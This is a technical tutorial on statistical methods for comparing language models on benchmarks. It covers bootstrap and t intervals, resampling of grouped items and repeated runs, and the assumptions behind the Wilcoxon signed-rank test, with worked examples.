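With exponential data, the t interval was the more accurate of the two up to 34 observations. Hesterberg remarks that people think of the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones, and that this is backward. The standard BCa interval doesn't correct for the narrowness either. One remedy is to use more extreme percentiles, such as the 0.1st and 99.9th for 5 items or the 1.6th and 98.4th for 20. This "expanded" percentile interval was more accurate than the t interval on exponential data with 7 or more observations, but it still needed 2,235 to meet the strict standard because it adds no correction for skewness.

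### P-values from shifted differences

Some software also uses the bootstrap for a significance test. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a Python library for comparing language models, includes a "null-shifted" version. The program subtracts m from every paired difference, so that the shifted differences average zero, as the null hypothesis requires. It then resamples them and counts how often a resampled mean is at least as far from zero as m was. With r resamples, of which x are that extreme, the usual estimate is

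p = (x + 1) / (r + 1)

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the observed result as one of the draws and prevents a p-value of zero. For the five differences, four of the shifted values are −0.2 and one is +0.8. The mean of a resample is at least 0.2 from zero unless the resample contains exactly one +0.8, so the exact p-value is 0.59. The t-test gives 0.37.

Shifting the differences leaves their shape unchanged, so the test has the same weakness as the basic interval. If the analyst calculates p for each direction separately and doubles the smaller value, the test rejects at 0.05 when the 95% basic interval excludes zero. This p-value can disagree with a percentile interval in the same report. For example, if the differences on 100 items have a skewness of 2 and a mean of 1.9 standard errors in A's favour, the percentile interval extends 1.87 standard errors below the mean and excludes zero. The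 shift test does not reject, because its threshold is 2.05 standard errors.

Hesterberg advises against shifting the data, because the test is inaccurate for skewed populations and the shifted values may be impossible. For example, a difference of −0.2 can't occur when both models' answers are scored only as right or wrong. The better bootstrap test compares the observed t statistic, m/SE, with the distribution of t\*, which is equivalent to checking whether the studentized interval excludes zero. Another option keeps the observed values but weights them unequally so that their average is zero. This can't work for the five differences, because none is negative.

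### How many resamples

Two people who analyse the same scores should get the same answer, apart from negligible random variation. Hesterberg turns this into a requirement. If the exact one-sided p-value is 0.025, the estimate should fall between 0.0225 and 0.0275 with 95% probability. This means

1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / r) ≤ 0.0025

which requires about 15,000 resamples. The same number keeps the limits of a percentile or studentized interval stable. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and more when a result is borderline.

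Efron suggested in 1993 that 1,000 resamples were enough for an interval, and the *Contrastive Decoding* study used that number. With 1,000 resamples, a two-sided p-value that is exactly 0.05 will typically be estimated at between 0.03 and 0.07, so the random seed could decide whether a difference counts as significant. With 10,000, the range is about 0.044 to 0.056. This noise is small compared with the uncertainty from sampling the items, which was Efron's argument for 1,000 when computers were slower. Computers are now fast enough that there is little reason to accept any avoidable noise.

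The number of resamples also limits how small a p-value can be. With 9,999 resamples, the minimum is 0.0001. In Chandrahas's comparison of nine models, the correction multiplies the smallest of the 36 p-values by 36. Every significant gap between neighbours on the leaderboard has a corrected p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times the minimum, so these identical values probably reflect the number of resamples more than the strength of the evidence.

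Extra resamples only reduce the noise from the random draws. They don't add information about the items, so an interval that is too narrow with 1,000 resamples will still be too narrow with a million.

### Coverage on simulated benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues' experiments show how this narrowness affects evaluation scores. In each experiment, they drew 100 true performance values at random and, for each value, simulated 200 benchmarks of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), giving 80,000 datasets per experiment. They checked how often different intervals contained the true value at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. The bootstrap intervals used the percentile method with 10,000 resamples, and the normal-theory interval used 1.96 rather than the t multiplier.

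Both methods' intervals contained the true value too rarely, whether for a single model's accuracy, for a comparison of two models tested on separate questions, or for a comparison of two models tested on the same questions. In the paired experiment, the two models' simulated answers were usually positively correlated, as they are on real benchmarks. Repeating the experiments with five random seeds changed the coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

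Part of the shortfall comes from models that get every item right or every item wrong, for which both intervals have zero width. The single-model experiment spread true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, so all n + 1 possible numbers of correct answers were equally likely. All-right and all-wrong results therefore make up 2/(n + 1) of datasets, which is 50% with 3 items, 18% with 10, and 2% with 100. At 100 items, the 95% normal interval missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time, and these datasets account for 2 of those 7.5 percentage points. For a model whose true accuracy is 50%, the same interval covers it 94.3% of the time. The warning therefore applies most strongly to benchmarks that are nearly solved or nearly impossible.

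Such results do occur. On the 15 problems of AIME 2025 II, a mathematics competition, Bowyer and colleagues found normal and bootstrap error bars that had shrunk to nothing. For a single model's accuracy they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy θ that satisfies

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

where p is the observed accuracy. The standard error comes from the candidate value θ instead of from p, so it doesn't vanish when p is 1. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally plausible, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a Beta(1 + number right, 1 + number wrong) distribution. For 15 correct answers out of 15, the Wilson interval is 0.80 to 1 and the Bayesian interval is 0.79 to 0.998.

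The Wilson formula doesn't extend to paired differences, so Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 candidate combinations of A's accuracy, B's accuracy and the correlation between them. They weight each combination by how well it predicts the numbers of questions that both models, only A, only B or neither answered correctly, then compute the interval from the weighted differences in accuracy.

The Bayesian intervals had an advantage in the main experiments because they assumed the same distribution of true accuracies that generated the data, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried other distributions, such as accuracies concentrated around 83%. The Bayesian intervals for a single model then became too wide on small samples, but their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal intervals. The recommendation seems sound for right-or-wrong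 scores.

It doesn't carry over directly to graded scores, which the experiments left out. Neither the Wilson formula nor the Beta distribution works with partial credit. Gaffke's interval does. For a single model's right-or-wrong scores, it reduces to the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider valid but wider than necessary.

Developers could catch some of these failures by simulation, but they need enough trials. Chandrahas checked the library's bootstrap intervals on 200 simulated datasets. If the true coverage is 95%, the coverage observed in 200 trials has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a true coverage of 92.5%.

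### Why a narrower interval may be worse

Papers sometimes present a narrow bootstrap interval as an advantage. *GRAPHNETZ* (Da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) describes software for comparing graph neural networks, which learn from networks such as molecules or citation links. The software trains each model with ten random seeds and by default reports a t interval for the average over seeds. It also offers a percentile bootstrap of the ten results, which Da Costa and Modenesi call "more honest" for metrics far from normal and "meaningfully tighter" when the results are skewed.

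A narrower interval is better only if it still contains the true value 95% of the time. With ten values, the percentile interval is about 18% narrower than the t interval even for normal data, and its coverage is about 90%. Coverage is even lower for skewed data, because the interval doesn't extend far enough toward the long tail.

Suppose nine training runs score 1.00 and one scores 0.70, for an average of 0.97. The t interval is 0.90 to 1.04, and the percentile bootstrap interval is 0.91 to 1.00. The bootstrap interval stops at the highest possible score, an advantage that Da Costa and Modenesi point out. But it extends slightly less far than the t interval at the lower end, where another failed run would pull the average down. One failure in ten runs is weak evidence about how often training fails, and resampling those runs adds no further evidence.

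To display every result as an average plus or minus one number, the software then reports half the width of the percentile interval. In this example, that gives 0.97 ± 0.045, or 0.925 to 1.015. This range again exceeds the maximum score, and it no longer reaches down to 0.91.

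## What to resample when items are grouped or runs are repeated

The t interval and the bootstrap both assume independent items, but many benchmarks contain related ones. A reading test may include sixteen questions about one passage, a multilingual test may contain the same question in ten languages, and a mathematics test may reuse one template with different numbers. Evaluators also often run a model several times on each item. In each case there are more scores than independent draws, and treating every score as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

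The analyst should resample the units that the benchmark's makers drew independently, and keep everything belonging to a unit together. In a reading test with several questions per passage, those units are whole passages. If the items were drawn independently and each was run several times, the analyst should resample items and keep all the runs of each one.

### Standard errors for grouped items

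For a mean difference m over n items, the clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √( sum over groups of (sum of d − m within the group)² )

where d is the paired difference on an item. If the items in a group tend to deviate from the mean in the same direction, their deviations add up before the squaring, and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary s/√n. Take an invented test with two questions on each of four passages, where the mean difference is 0.1:

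| Passage | Paired differences | Deviations from 0.1 | Sum of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |

The squared sums total 0.56, so the clustered standard error is √0.56 / 8, or 0.094, compared with 0.076 from the ordinary formula. Statistical software usually also multiplies by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of groups, which gives 0.108 here. When the groups are equal in size, this corrected value is the same as averaging the scores within each passage and applying s/√n to the four averages.

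Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio, which estimates how many independent questions would be equally informative.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
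| MGSM (translated mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 questions | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

The ratio depends on the group size and on how similar the scores within a group are. For groups of k items whose scores have a correlation of ρ, grouping multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (k − 1)ρ

With ten languages per question, MGSM's ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28. These ratios are for single models' scores. The ratio for a comparison will often be smaller, because a passage that is equally hard for both models has no effect on their paired differences. The analyst has to compute this ratio from the differences to be sure.

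The matching bootstrap draws G whole groups with replacement, keeps every item in each drawn group, and averages the differences over all the items drawn. Chandrahas's library has a function for this. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of resampling groups on a benchmark of research ideas. Four models each wrote a proposal for 200 sets of related papers, and an AI judge compared every pair of proposals within a set, which made 1,200 comparisons. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals for the models' strengths by 11% (GPT-5.2) to 27% (GLM-5). The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples with both methods because the gaps between the models were large.

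Some analysts also resample the items within each drawn group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this "hierarchical" bootstrap as the more conservative choice. The extra step counts some variation twice, since the group averages already differ partly because of chance within the groups. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, where each group was a coding problem with five runs, the extra step widened intervals by 0.3–4.8%, which roughly offset the percentile method's overly narrow intervals. Coverage was 94.9–95.6% with the extra step and 93.5–94.8% without it. The extra step could widen an interval by up to about 40% if the groups barely differ and each has many noisy members.

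It isn't always obvious which groups to resample. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, has 250 templates, but they come from 100 original questions, so templates from the same question aren't independent either. A grouping that explains a lot of variance may also be the wrong one to resample. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) divides the 500 problems of MATH-500 into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 58% of the time when each simulated benchmark used only 12 of the 35 combinations, and 99% of the time when every benchmark had the same mix. Subjects are therefore the right unit only if a new version of the benchmark would have a new random set of subjects.

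### How many sources a benchmark needs

Qiu also tested whether evaluators can predict the cost of grouping before they run an evaluation. A small mathematics model answered GSM-Symbolic problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew benchmarks of 100 problems from different numbers of templates:

| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
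|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. Success rates on problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74, so going from 5 to 10 problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

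Grouping matters less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where the correlation within a repository is about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories provided only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

To plan a new evaluation, Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results and puts it into the design effect. On SWE-bench with two repositories, the results of three earlier systems were enough to predict the extra spread for a typical new system, with a median error of 1%. The simple formula did worse on GSM-Symbolic. It predicted that the standard deviation would grow 2.8-fold from the first row to the last, but it grew 3.5-fold on held-out questions. The 100-template benchmarks used a large share of the available templates, so their scores varied less than the formula assumes. A version that accounts for this predicted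 the growth almost exactly.

These predictions are for one model's score, and the correlation ranged from below 0.01 to above 0.07 across SWE-bench systems. Someone planning a comparison would therefore do better to estimate the correlation from the paired differences between earlier models.

### Several runs of each item

Suppose a model answers each of n items R times. The variance of its average score then has two parts:

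variance = (B + W/R) / n

B is the variance between items, which arises because some items are harder for the model than others. W is the average variance within an item, which arises because the model answers differently from run to run. More runs per item shrink only W's contribution to the variance of the mean score, so even unlimited runs can't reduce that variance by more than a factor of 1 + W/B.

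In Miller's example, scores are right or wrong and the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. Extra runs may help less on real benchmarks. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, and unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Those runs used a sampling temperature of 0.3, and the gain would probably be larger at higher temperatures, which make a model's answers more random.

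For a comparison of two models, B is the variance of the true paired differences and W is the sum of both models' within-item variances. Pairing shrinks B but not W, so repeated runs help a comparison more than a single score. If the two models in Miller's example have true scores with a correlation of 0.5, repeated runs can reduce the variance of the difference by up to 80%, compared with 67% for a single score. With the median figures from Zhou and colleagues and a correlation of 0.8, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for the difference by about 39%, compared with 14% for a single score.

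Runs stop being worthwhile once W/R is small compared with B, or earlier if the money would buy more precision as new items. If a new item costs c(item) and one run costs c(run), the best number of runs is

R = √( (W/B) × c(item)/c(run) )

On the LeetCode problems, repeating runs would be worthwhile if adding a new problem took more resources than about 3.5 runs. Five runs per problem would be ideal if adding one took the resources of about 88 runs. Using somewhat more or fewer runs than the optimum makes little difference. Two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate of B and W.

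Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove the noise. In the even-spread example with two possible answers, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so every score becomes a fixed 0 or 1. W falls from 1/6 to 0, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single run before, but repeating runs can no longer reduce it.

Each item's runs should be averaged before any paired test. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (Zhang, Tang and Zhu, 2026) averages over five random seeds per problem, then applies both the signed-rank test and the bootstrap to one number per problem, because results for the same problem are not independent. Suppose each model gives the same answer to an item on every run. Counting ten runs as separate items then copies every paired difference ten times, and the t statistic grows by a factor of √10. A t of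 0.8 (p = 0.43) becomes 2.5 (p = 0.01) without any new information. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the interval that treated all 495 runs as independent contained the true score for new problems only 60–72% of the time.

If the claim is only about the problems in the benchmark, the runs are the independent draws, and the analyst should hold the problems fixed. The variance of a score is then W/(nR). In the same simulations, resampling the five runs within each problem gave intervals with 86–91% coverage, because it in effect divides by 5 instead of 4 when estimating W and so underestimates it. Intervals from the formula, with 4 as the divisor, had 91–95% coverage.

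All of this assumes that the noise on different items is independent. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks with an AI judge. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Independent noise would give a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points at the same average score, so some condition may have shifted many tasks together within a run, although 23 runs are too few to be sure. The spread across items can't reveal such a shift, so it is worth comparing whole-run averages too. These shifts may usually be small, as in *ReasonBENCH* (2025), where they explain about 1% of the variance in scores. Reruns can still matter, because noise on single items is part of the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

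### Significance tests on resamples

Some metrics, such as the F1 score, have one value for a whole test set and no per-item scores, so there are no paired differences to put into a signed-rank test. Saha Roy, Wallace and Aslam (2024) describe a workaround in *Don't Pay Attention, PLANT It*, which they use for PLANT, their method for assigning labels to documents. They compute the metric for both models on N bootstrap resamples or N cross-validation folds, then apply the signed-rank test to the N pairs of scores.

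With bootstrap resamples, this test answers the wrong question. The resampled differences centre on the observed difference, which is almost never exactly zero, and the test checks whether their centre is zero. With enough resamples it will always find that it isn't. Suppose the observed difference is one standard error, for which an ordinary test gives p = 0.32. If the resampled differences are roughly normal, the signed-rank test typically gives:

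| Resamples | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1,000 | 23 | about 10⁻¹¹⁷ |

The z statistic grows with √N, so the analyst can make the p-value as small as desired by drawing more resamples. With a valid bootstrap p-value, more resamples only add precision, so *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) could use a million per test without inflating significance.

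Saha Roy and colleagues caution that the resamples are not strictly independent. They rely mainly on the bootstrap interval and call a gain significant only if that interval also excludes zero. This protects their conclusions from the worst effects of the dependence, but the conclusions then rest entirely on the interval. For F1, the analyst can omit the signed-rank test and recompute the metric on resampled documents.

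They prefer to use the test when "independent replicates" such as cross-validation folds are available. Those aren't independent either, because the training sets overlap. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example with 50 differences from repeated splits of one dataset, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary t-test gives p = 0.000055. The Nadeau–Bengio correction, which replaces 1/50 in the variance with 1/50 plus the ratio of test to training data, gives p = 0.091. With that ratio at 1/9, t would reach only 1.88 even with infinitely many splits, which is too low for significance. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) also found, in experiments with image classifiers, that the amount of data limited the corrected test's power and that extra splits didn't help.

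### When there are few groups

Group-level methods need many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. It also cites false-positive rates of 8–12%, instead of 5%, with 11 to 20 groups. The group bootstrap is also unreliable with few groups. For 40 SWE-bench tasks, Qiu found that the bootstrap's 95% interval had 91% coverage with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository, coverage was zero because every resample contained the same 40 tasks.

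An interval can be too narrow even when the analyst resamples the right unit, if there are too few units. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) resamples five pairings of models instead of single conversations and gets intervals about 1.5 times as wide. This is better, but a percentile interval from five units is still much too narrow.

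The simplest remedy is to average within each group and use a t interval with G − 1 degrees of freedom. For the four passages above, this gives −0.24 to 0.44, whereas treating the eight questions as independent gives −0.08 to 0.28. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a study of reinforcement learning, supports using t rather than the bootstrap here. With very few training runs per algorithm, the bootstrap test had a false-positive rate of around 10%, while a t-test stayed just above 5%. Gaffke's interval also works on group averages, since they have the same limits as the item values. If the groups are equal in size, its guarantee holds however few groups there are, but the interval will be wide.

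For a p-value, the analyst can use the wild cluster bootstrap. Each repetition keeps all the groups, reverses the sign of every difference in a randomly chosen set of groups, and recomputes the t statistic with its clustered standard error. The p-value is the share of these statistics at least as far from zero as the original. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) applies a regression version to 22 groups of tasks, and the p-value rises from 0.0002 to 0.0018. With five groups there are only 32 sign patterns, so p can't fall below 0.06 and no result can be significant at 0.05.

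Resampling whole groups can also be unreliable when the outcome is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, using 20 items with 84 answers each. For harmful answers, the clustered formula gives p = 0.025, while a studentized group bootstrap gives 0.18 because some resamples contain almost no variation, which makes their standard errors unstable. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result. The instability is a good reason to doubt the 0.18, but the formula is also unreliable with 20 groups and tends to give p-values that are too small, so the result is best treated as unsettled.

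With only one or two groups, the scores contain almost no information about how much groups differ, so the analyst must get this information elsewhere. Qiu multiplies the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, taking the correlation from earlier results. This restored coverage to 94–95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. It worked less well for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, with 76% coverage on the benchmarks with 10 templates. If there are no earlier results, the analyst can treat the groups as fixed and resample the items within them, but the conclusion then applies only to those passages or repositories.

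## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test and what it tests

The t-test and the usual bootstrap both use the average difference between two models. The signed-rank test replaces each difference with its rank by size, so the largest difference counts for only one rank more than the next largest, however far apart they are. This limits the influence of a few extreme items, but the test can also give a significant result in favour of the model with the lower average.

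### Ranks and sign patterns

Frank Wilcoxon published the test in 1945. The procedure is:

1. Subtract model B's score from model A's on every item.
2. Rank the differences by absolute size, giving the smallest rank 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the differences that favour A, and separately the ranks of those that favour B.
4. Calculate how often chance alone would split the ranks at least this unevenly.

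Here are five invented differences:

| Item | Paired difference | Rank | Counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 | 1 | A |
| 2 | +0.05 | 2 | A |
| 3 | −0.11 | 3 | B |
| 4 | +0.20 | 4 | A |
| 5 | +0.34 | 5 | A |

A's rank sum is 12 and B's is 3. The ranks from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, which is 15 here, so either sum determines the other.

Under the null hypothesis, a difference of any given size is equally likely to favour either model. The five ranks then have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sign patterns. B's rank sum is 3 or less in five of them: when B has no ranks, only rank 1, only rank 2, only rank 3, or ranks 1 and 2. The one-sided p-value is therefore 5/32, or 0.16, and the two-sided p-value is 0.31. With five ranks, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.06, the same limit as in the wild cluster bootstrap with five groups.

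The number of patterns doubles with each extra item, but software doesn't need to list them. Let N(n, s) be the number of patterns of n ranks in which A's ranks add up to s. The largest rank, n, counts either for B or for A, so

N(n, s) = N(n − 1, s) + N(n − 1, s − n)

For larger benchmarks, a normal approximation is enough. Rank r adds either r or 0 to A's sum with equal probability, which has a mean of r/2 and a variance of r²/4. Adding these up over all the ranks gives

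mean = n(n + 1)/4

variance = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24

z = (A's rank sum − mean) / √variance

The scores don't appear in these formulas. If there are no ties or zeros, the null distribution is the same for every benchmark with n items, which is why textbooks call the test distribution-free.

### The general method: flipping signs

The signed-rank test is one version of the sign-flip permutation test, also known as a randomization test. In the general test, an analyst chooses a statistic, such as the mean difference, and calculates it from the observed differences. The analyst then reverses the sign of each difference with probability one half, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these results that are at least as far from zero as the observed one, after adding 1 to both the number of such results and the total number of repetitions, as in the bootstrap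 test.

Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, explain that if A and B were the same system, it would be arbitrary which of an item's two scores was labeled "A", and that swapping the labels reverses the sign of the difference.

Their example compares two search systems on 50 queries from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations. Each system gets a score between 0 and 1 on each query, and the two systems averaged 0.258 and 0.206. Listing all 2⁵⁰ sign patterns would take too long, so they drew 100,000 at random. The averages differed by at least 0.052 in 1,380 of them, which gives p = 0.0138. The t-test gave p = 0.0153.

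The analyst can use any statistic in this procedure. Using rank sums gives the signed-rank test, and using the number of items won gives the sign test. On the same 50 queries, these tests gave p-values of 0.056 and 0.32, respectively. Ranks were practical in 1945 because one printed table could serve every dataset of a given size, but a computer can now flip the signs of the original differences just as easily.

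Smucker and colleagues prefer the randomization test partly because it doesn't require the items to be a random sample. The p-value for the tested items is valid without that assumption, but a claim about new items still requires it.

A sign-flip test of the mean also remains approximately valid on large benchmarks when the differences aren't symmetric. If the true average is zero, the spread of the flipped means is close to the standard error. On smaller benchmarks, the test doesn't correct for skewness, because flipping signs always produces a symmetric distribution.

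### Symmetry about zero

The exact null hypothesis of the signed-rank test is that the paired differences are symmetric about zero. This means that, for any margin x, model A is as likely to beat model B by at least x as to lose by at least x. The R Project's manual page for the test, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, states the null hypothesis in terms of symmetry.

The score differences are symmetric about zero when two models are interchangeable, for example if someone runs the same model twice under different names. The test then keeps its stated error rate whatever the distribution of the scores. But if model A wins rarely but by a lot, and model B wins often but by a little, the differences can average zero and still be far from symmetric. A small p-value is therefore evidence against symmetry about zero, but it doesn't show whether the averages differ or the differences are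 only asymmetric.

Li and Johnson (2014) point out that statisticians use the name "signed-rank test" for both a test of symmetry and a test of the median that assumes symmetry. The two tests use the same statistic. If the differences are symmetric, their mean and median are equal, so a result about the median also applies to the mean. An analyst who reads a significant result as "A has the higher mean" is therefore assuming symmetry.

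Many analysts may not know that they are assuming symmetry. Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that 18 describe non-parametric methods as free of some kind of assumption, and nine call them distribution-free. Urbano argues that symmetry is a much stronger requirement than the t-test's, which is that the average be approximately normal. This seems right for comparing averages, because adding items tends to bring the average closer to normal but doesn't make the differences more symmetric.

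*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, notes that strict use of the signed-rank test would require testing for symmetry first. In practice people skip that step, as does the tutorial. Adding it would not help much, for the same reasons that a normality check is a poor way to decide whether to use the t-test.

### The pseudomedian and the Hodges–Lehmann estimate

The Walsh averages show what the test responds to without symmetry. They are the averages of the two differences in every pair of items, including each item paired with itself, so there are n(n + 1)/2 of them. If there are no ties or zeros, A's rank sum equals the number of positive Walsh averages.

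This is because the average of two differences has the same sign as the one that is larger in absolute value. A win for A with rank r therefore produces r positive averages, one with itself and one with each of the r − 1 smaller differences. In the five-item example, B's win of 0.11 is larger than A's wins of 0.02 and 0.05, so its average with each of them is negative. Its average with itself is also negative, which makes three negative averages, equal to B's rank sum.

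On a large benchmark, the result therefore depends on whether the average score difference of two randomly drawn items favours A more than half the time. The corresponding measure of centre is the pseudomedian, the median of the average of two independently drawn differences. It equals the mean and the median when the distribution of differences is symmetric, but otherwise it generally equals neither.

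Consider a population in which each of A's wins is larger than every one of B's. Two random items then favour B only if B won both of them:

| Share of items A wins | Pairs that favour A | Favoured by the median | Favoured by the signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | B | B |
| 40% | 64% | B | A |
| 60% | 84% | A | A |

The signed-rank test favours A once A's share of wins exceeds 1 − √½, or 29.3%, while the median favours A only above 50%. The average depends on the sizes of the wins, so it could favour either model in the first two rows.

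The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is the median of the observed Walsh averages. It estimates the pseudomedian and is the natural effect size to report with a signed-rank test. *Error-free milestones in error prone measurements* (2009) equivalently describes it as the value that, when subtracted from every difference, brings the rank sum to its null mean of n(n + 1)/4. For the five differences, the estimate is 0.11, close to their mean of 0.10.

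To get a confidence interval, the analyst sorts the Walsh averages and counts in the same number of places from each end, as course notes from the University of Minnesota describe. For a 95% interval on a large benchmark, that number is approximately

k = n(n + 1)/4 − 1.96 × √variance

The interval's coverage also depends on symmetry, because the variance formula assumes it. Suppose A wins 29.3% of items and every win is larger than any loss. Two random items, taken together, are then equally likely to favour either model, but the true standard deviation of the rank sum is about 11% larger than the formula gives. On a large benchmark, the test would therefore report a difference about 8% of the time instead of 5%. *The robusTest package* (Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2022) offers R versions of common tests that avoid such errors by estimating the standard deviation from the data. This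 makes the error rate more accurate, but the test still doesn't compare averages.

### A 100-item example with two winners

Suppose A loses on 80 items, by 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.080, and wins on 20 items, by 0.81, 0.82 and so on up to 1.00.

A is clearly better on average. Its wins add up to 18.10 points and its losses to 3.24, for a net gain of 14.86 points over 100 items, or a mean difference of +0.149. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.38, so the standard error is 0.038 and t is 3.9 (p = 0.0002). The 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.22. The differences have a skewness of 1.5, but Hesterberg's correction shifts the interval only slightly, to between 0.08 and 0.23.

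For the signed-rank test, B's 80 wins have ranks 1 to 80, which add up to 3,240. A's 20 wins have ranks 81 to 100, which add up to 1,810. Under the null hypothesis, each sum has a mean of 2,525 and a standard deviation of 290.8:

z = (1,810 − 2,525) / 290.8 = −2.46

The p-value is 0.014, in favour of B.

Of the 5,050 Walsh averages, 3,240 are negative. Their median, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, is −0.027. Counting in 1,955 places from each end of the sorted list gives an interval from −0.036 to −0.0125. The ordinary median of the differences is −0.0305.

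Sign flips give the same contradiction, depending on the statistic:

| Statistic | Observed value | Two-sided p-value | Model favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +0.149 | about 0.0001 | A |
| Rank sums, A to B | 1,810 to 3,240 | 0.014 | B |
| Items won, A to B | 20 to 80 | about 10⁻⁹ | B |

All three tests reject the null hypothesis that the differences are symmetric about zero. This is correct, because the differences are very lopsided. The tests differ in which model they favor because A has the higher average but B does slightly better on most items.

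For most purposes A is the better model here, because switching from A to B would raise the score by about 0.04 on four items out of five and lower it by about 0.9 on the fifth.

The ranks would be the same if A's wins were a tenth as large, ranging from 0.081 to 0.100. The mean difference would then be −0.014, and the t-test would also favour B, with p = 0.013. The signed-rank test gives z = −2.46 in both cases, so a reader can't infer from it which model has the higher average.

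### Ties

The formulas above assume that no two differences have the same absolute value and that none is zero. Benchmark scores often break both assumptions. A rubric with ten equally weighted criteria produces only multiples of 0.1, and two strong models may both get full marks on most items.

Differences of equal size are usually each given the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. In the coding example from the first section, four differences are +0.1 and one is −0.7. The four small ones would occupy ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, and the large one gets 5. A's rank sum is 10 and B's is 5, so the result favors A, although B has the higher average. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.75.

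Giving tied differences their average rank changes the null distribution. On a small benchmark, a program can compute the exact distribution by going through every pattern of signs on those ranks. The University of Minnesota notes do this for 12 differences and get a one-sided p-value of 0.0335, compared with 0.0386 from a table that assumes no ties. For a normal approximation, the variance is a quarter of the sum of the squared ranks, whatever ranks the differences receive.

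Rounding errors can break ties. A computer calculates 0.8 − 0.7 as slightly more than 0.1 and 0.7 − 0.6 as slightly less, so the two differences get different ranks. In an example from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, such errors change the one-sided p-value for four pairs of scores from 0.50 to 0.56. Rounding the differences before ranking them avoids the problem.

### Differences of zero

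Wilcoxon recommended dropping items with a difference of zero and ranking the rest. In 1959, John Pratt showed that this can produce a paradox, using these 13 observations:

0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17, −18

With the zero dropped, the only negative value has rank 12. Of the 4,096 sign patterns for 12 ranks, 70 have a negative rank sum of 12 or less, so the one-sided p-value for a positive centre is 70/4,096, or 0.0171.

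If we lower every observation by 0.5, the zero becomes −0.5 and gets rank 1, while −18 becomes −18.5 and gets rank 13. The negative rank sum is 14, and the p-value is 109/8,192, or 0.0133. The evidence for a positive centre now looks stronger, even though every observation is lower.

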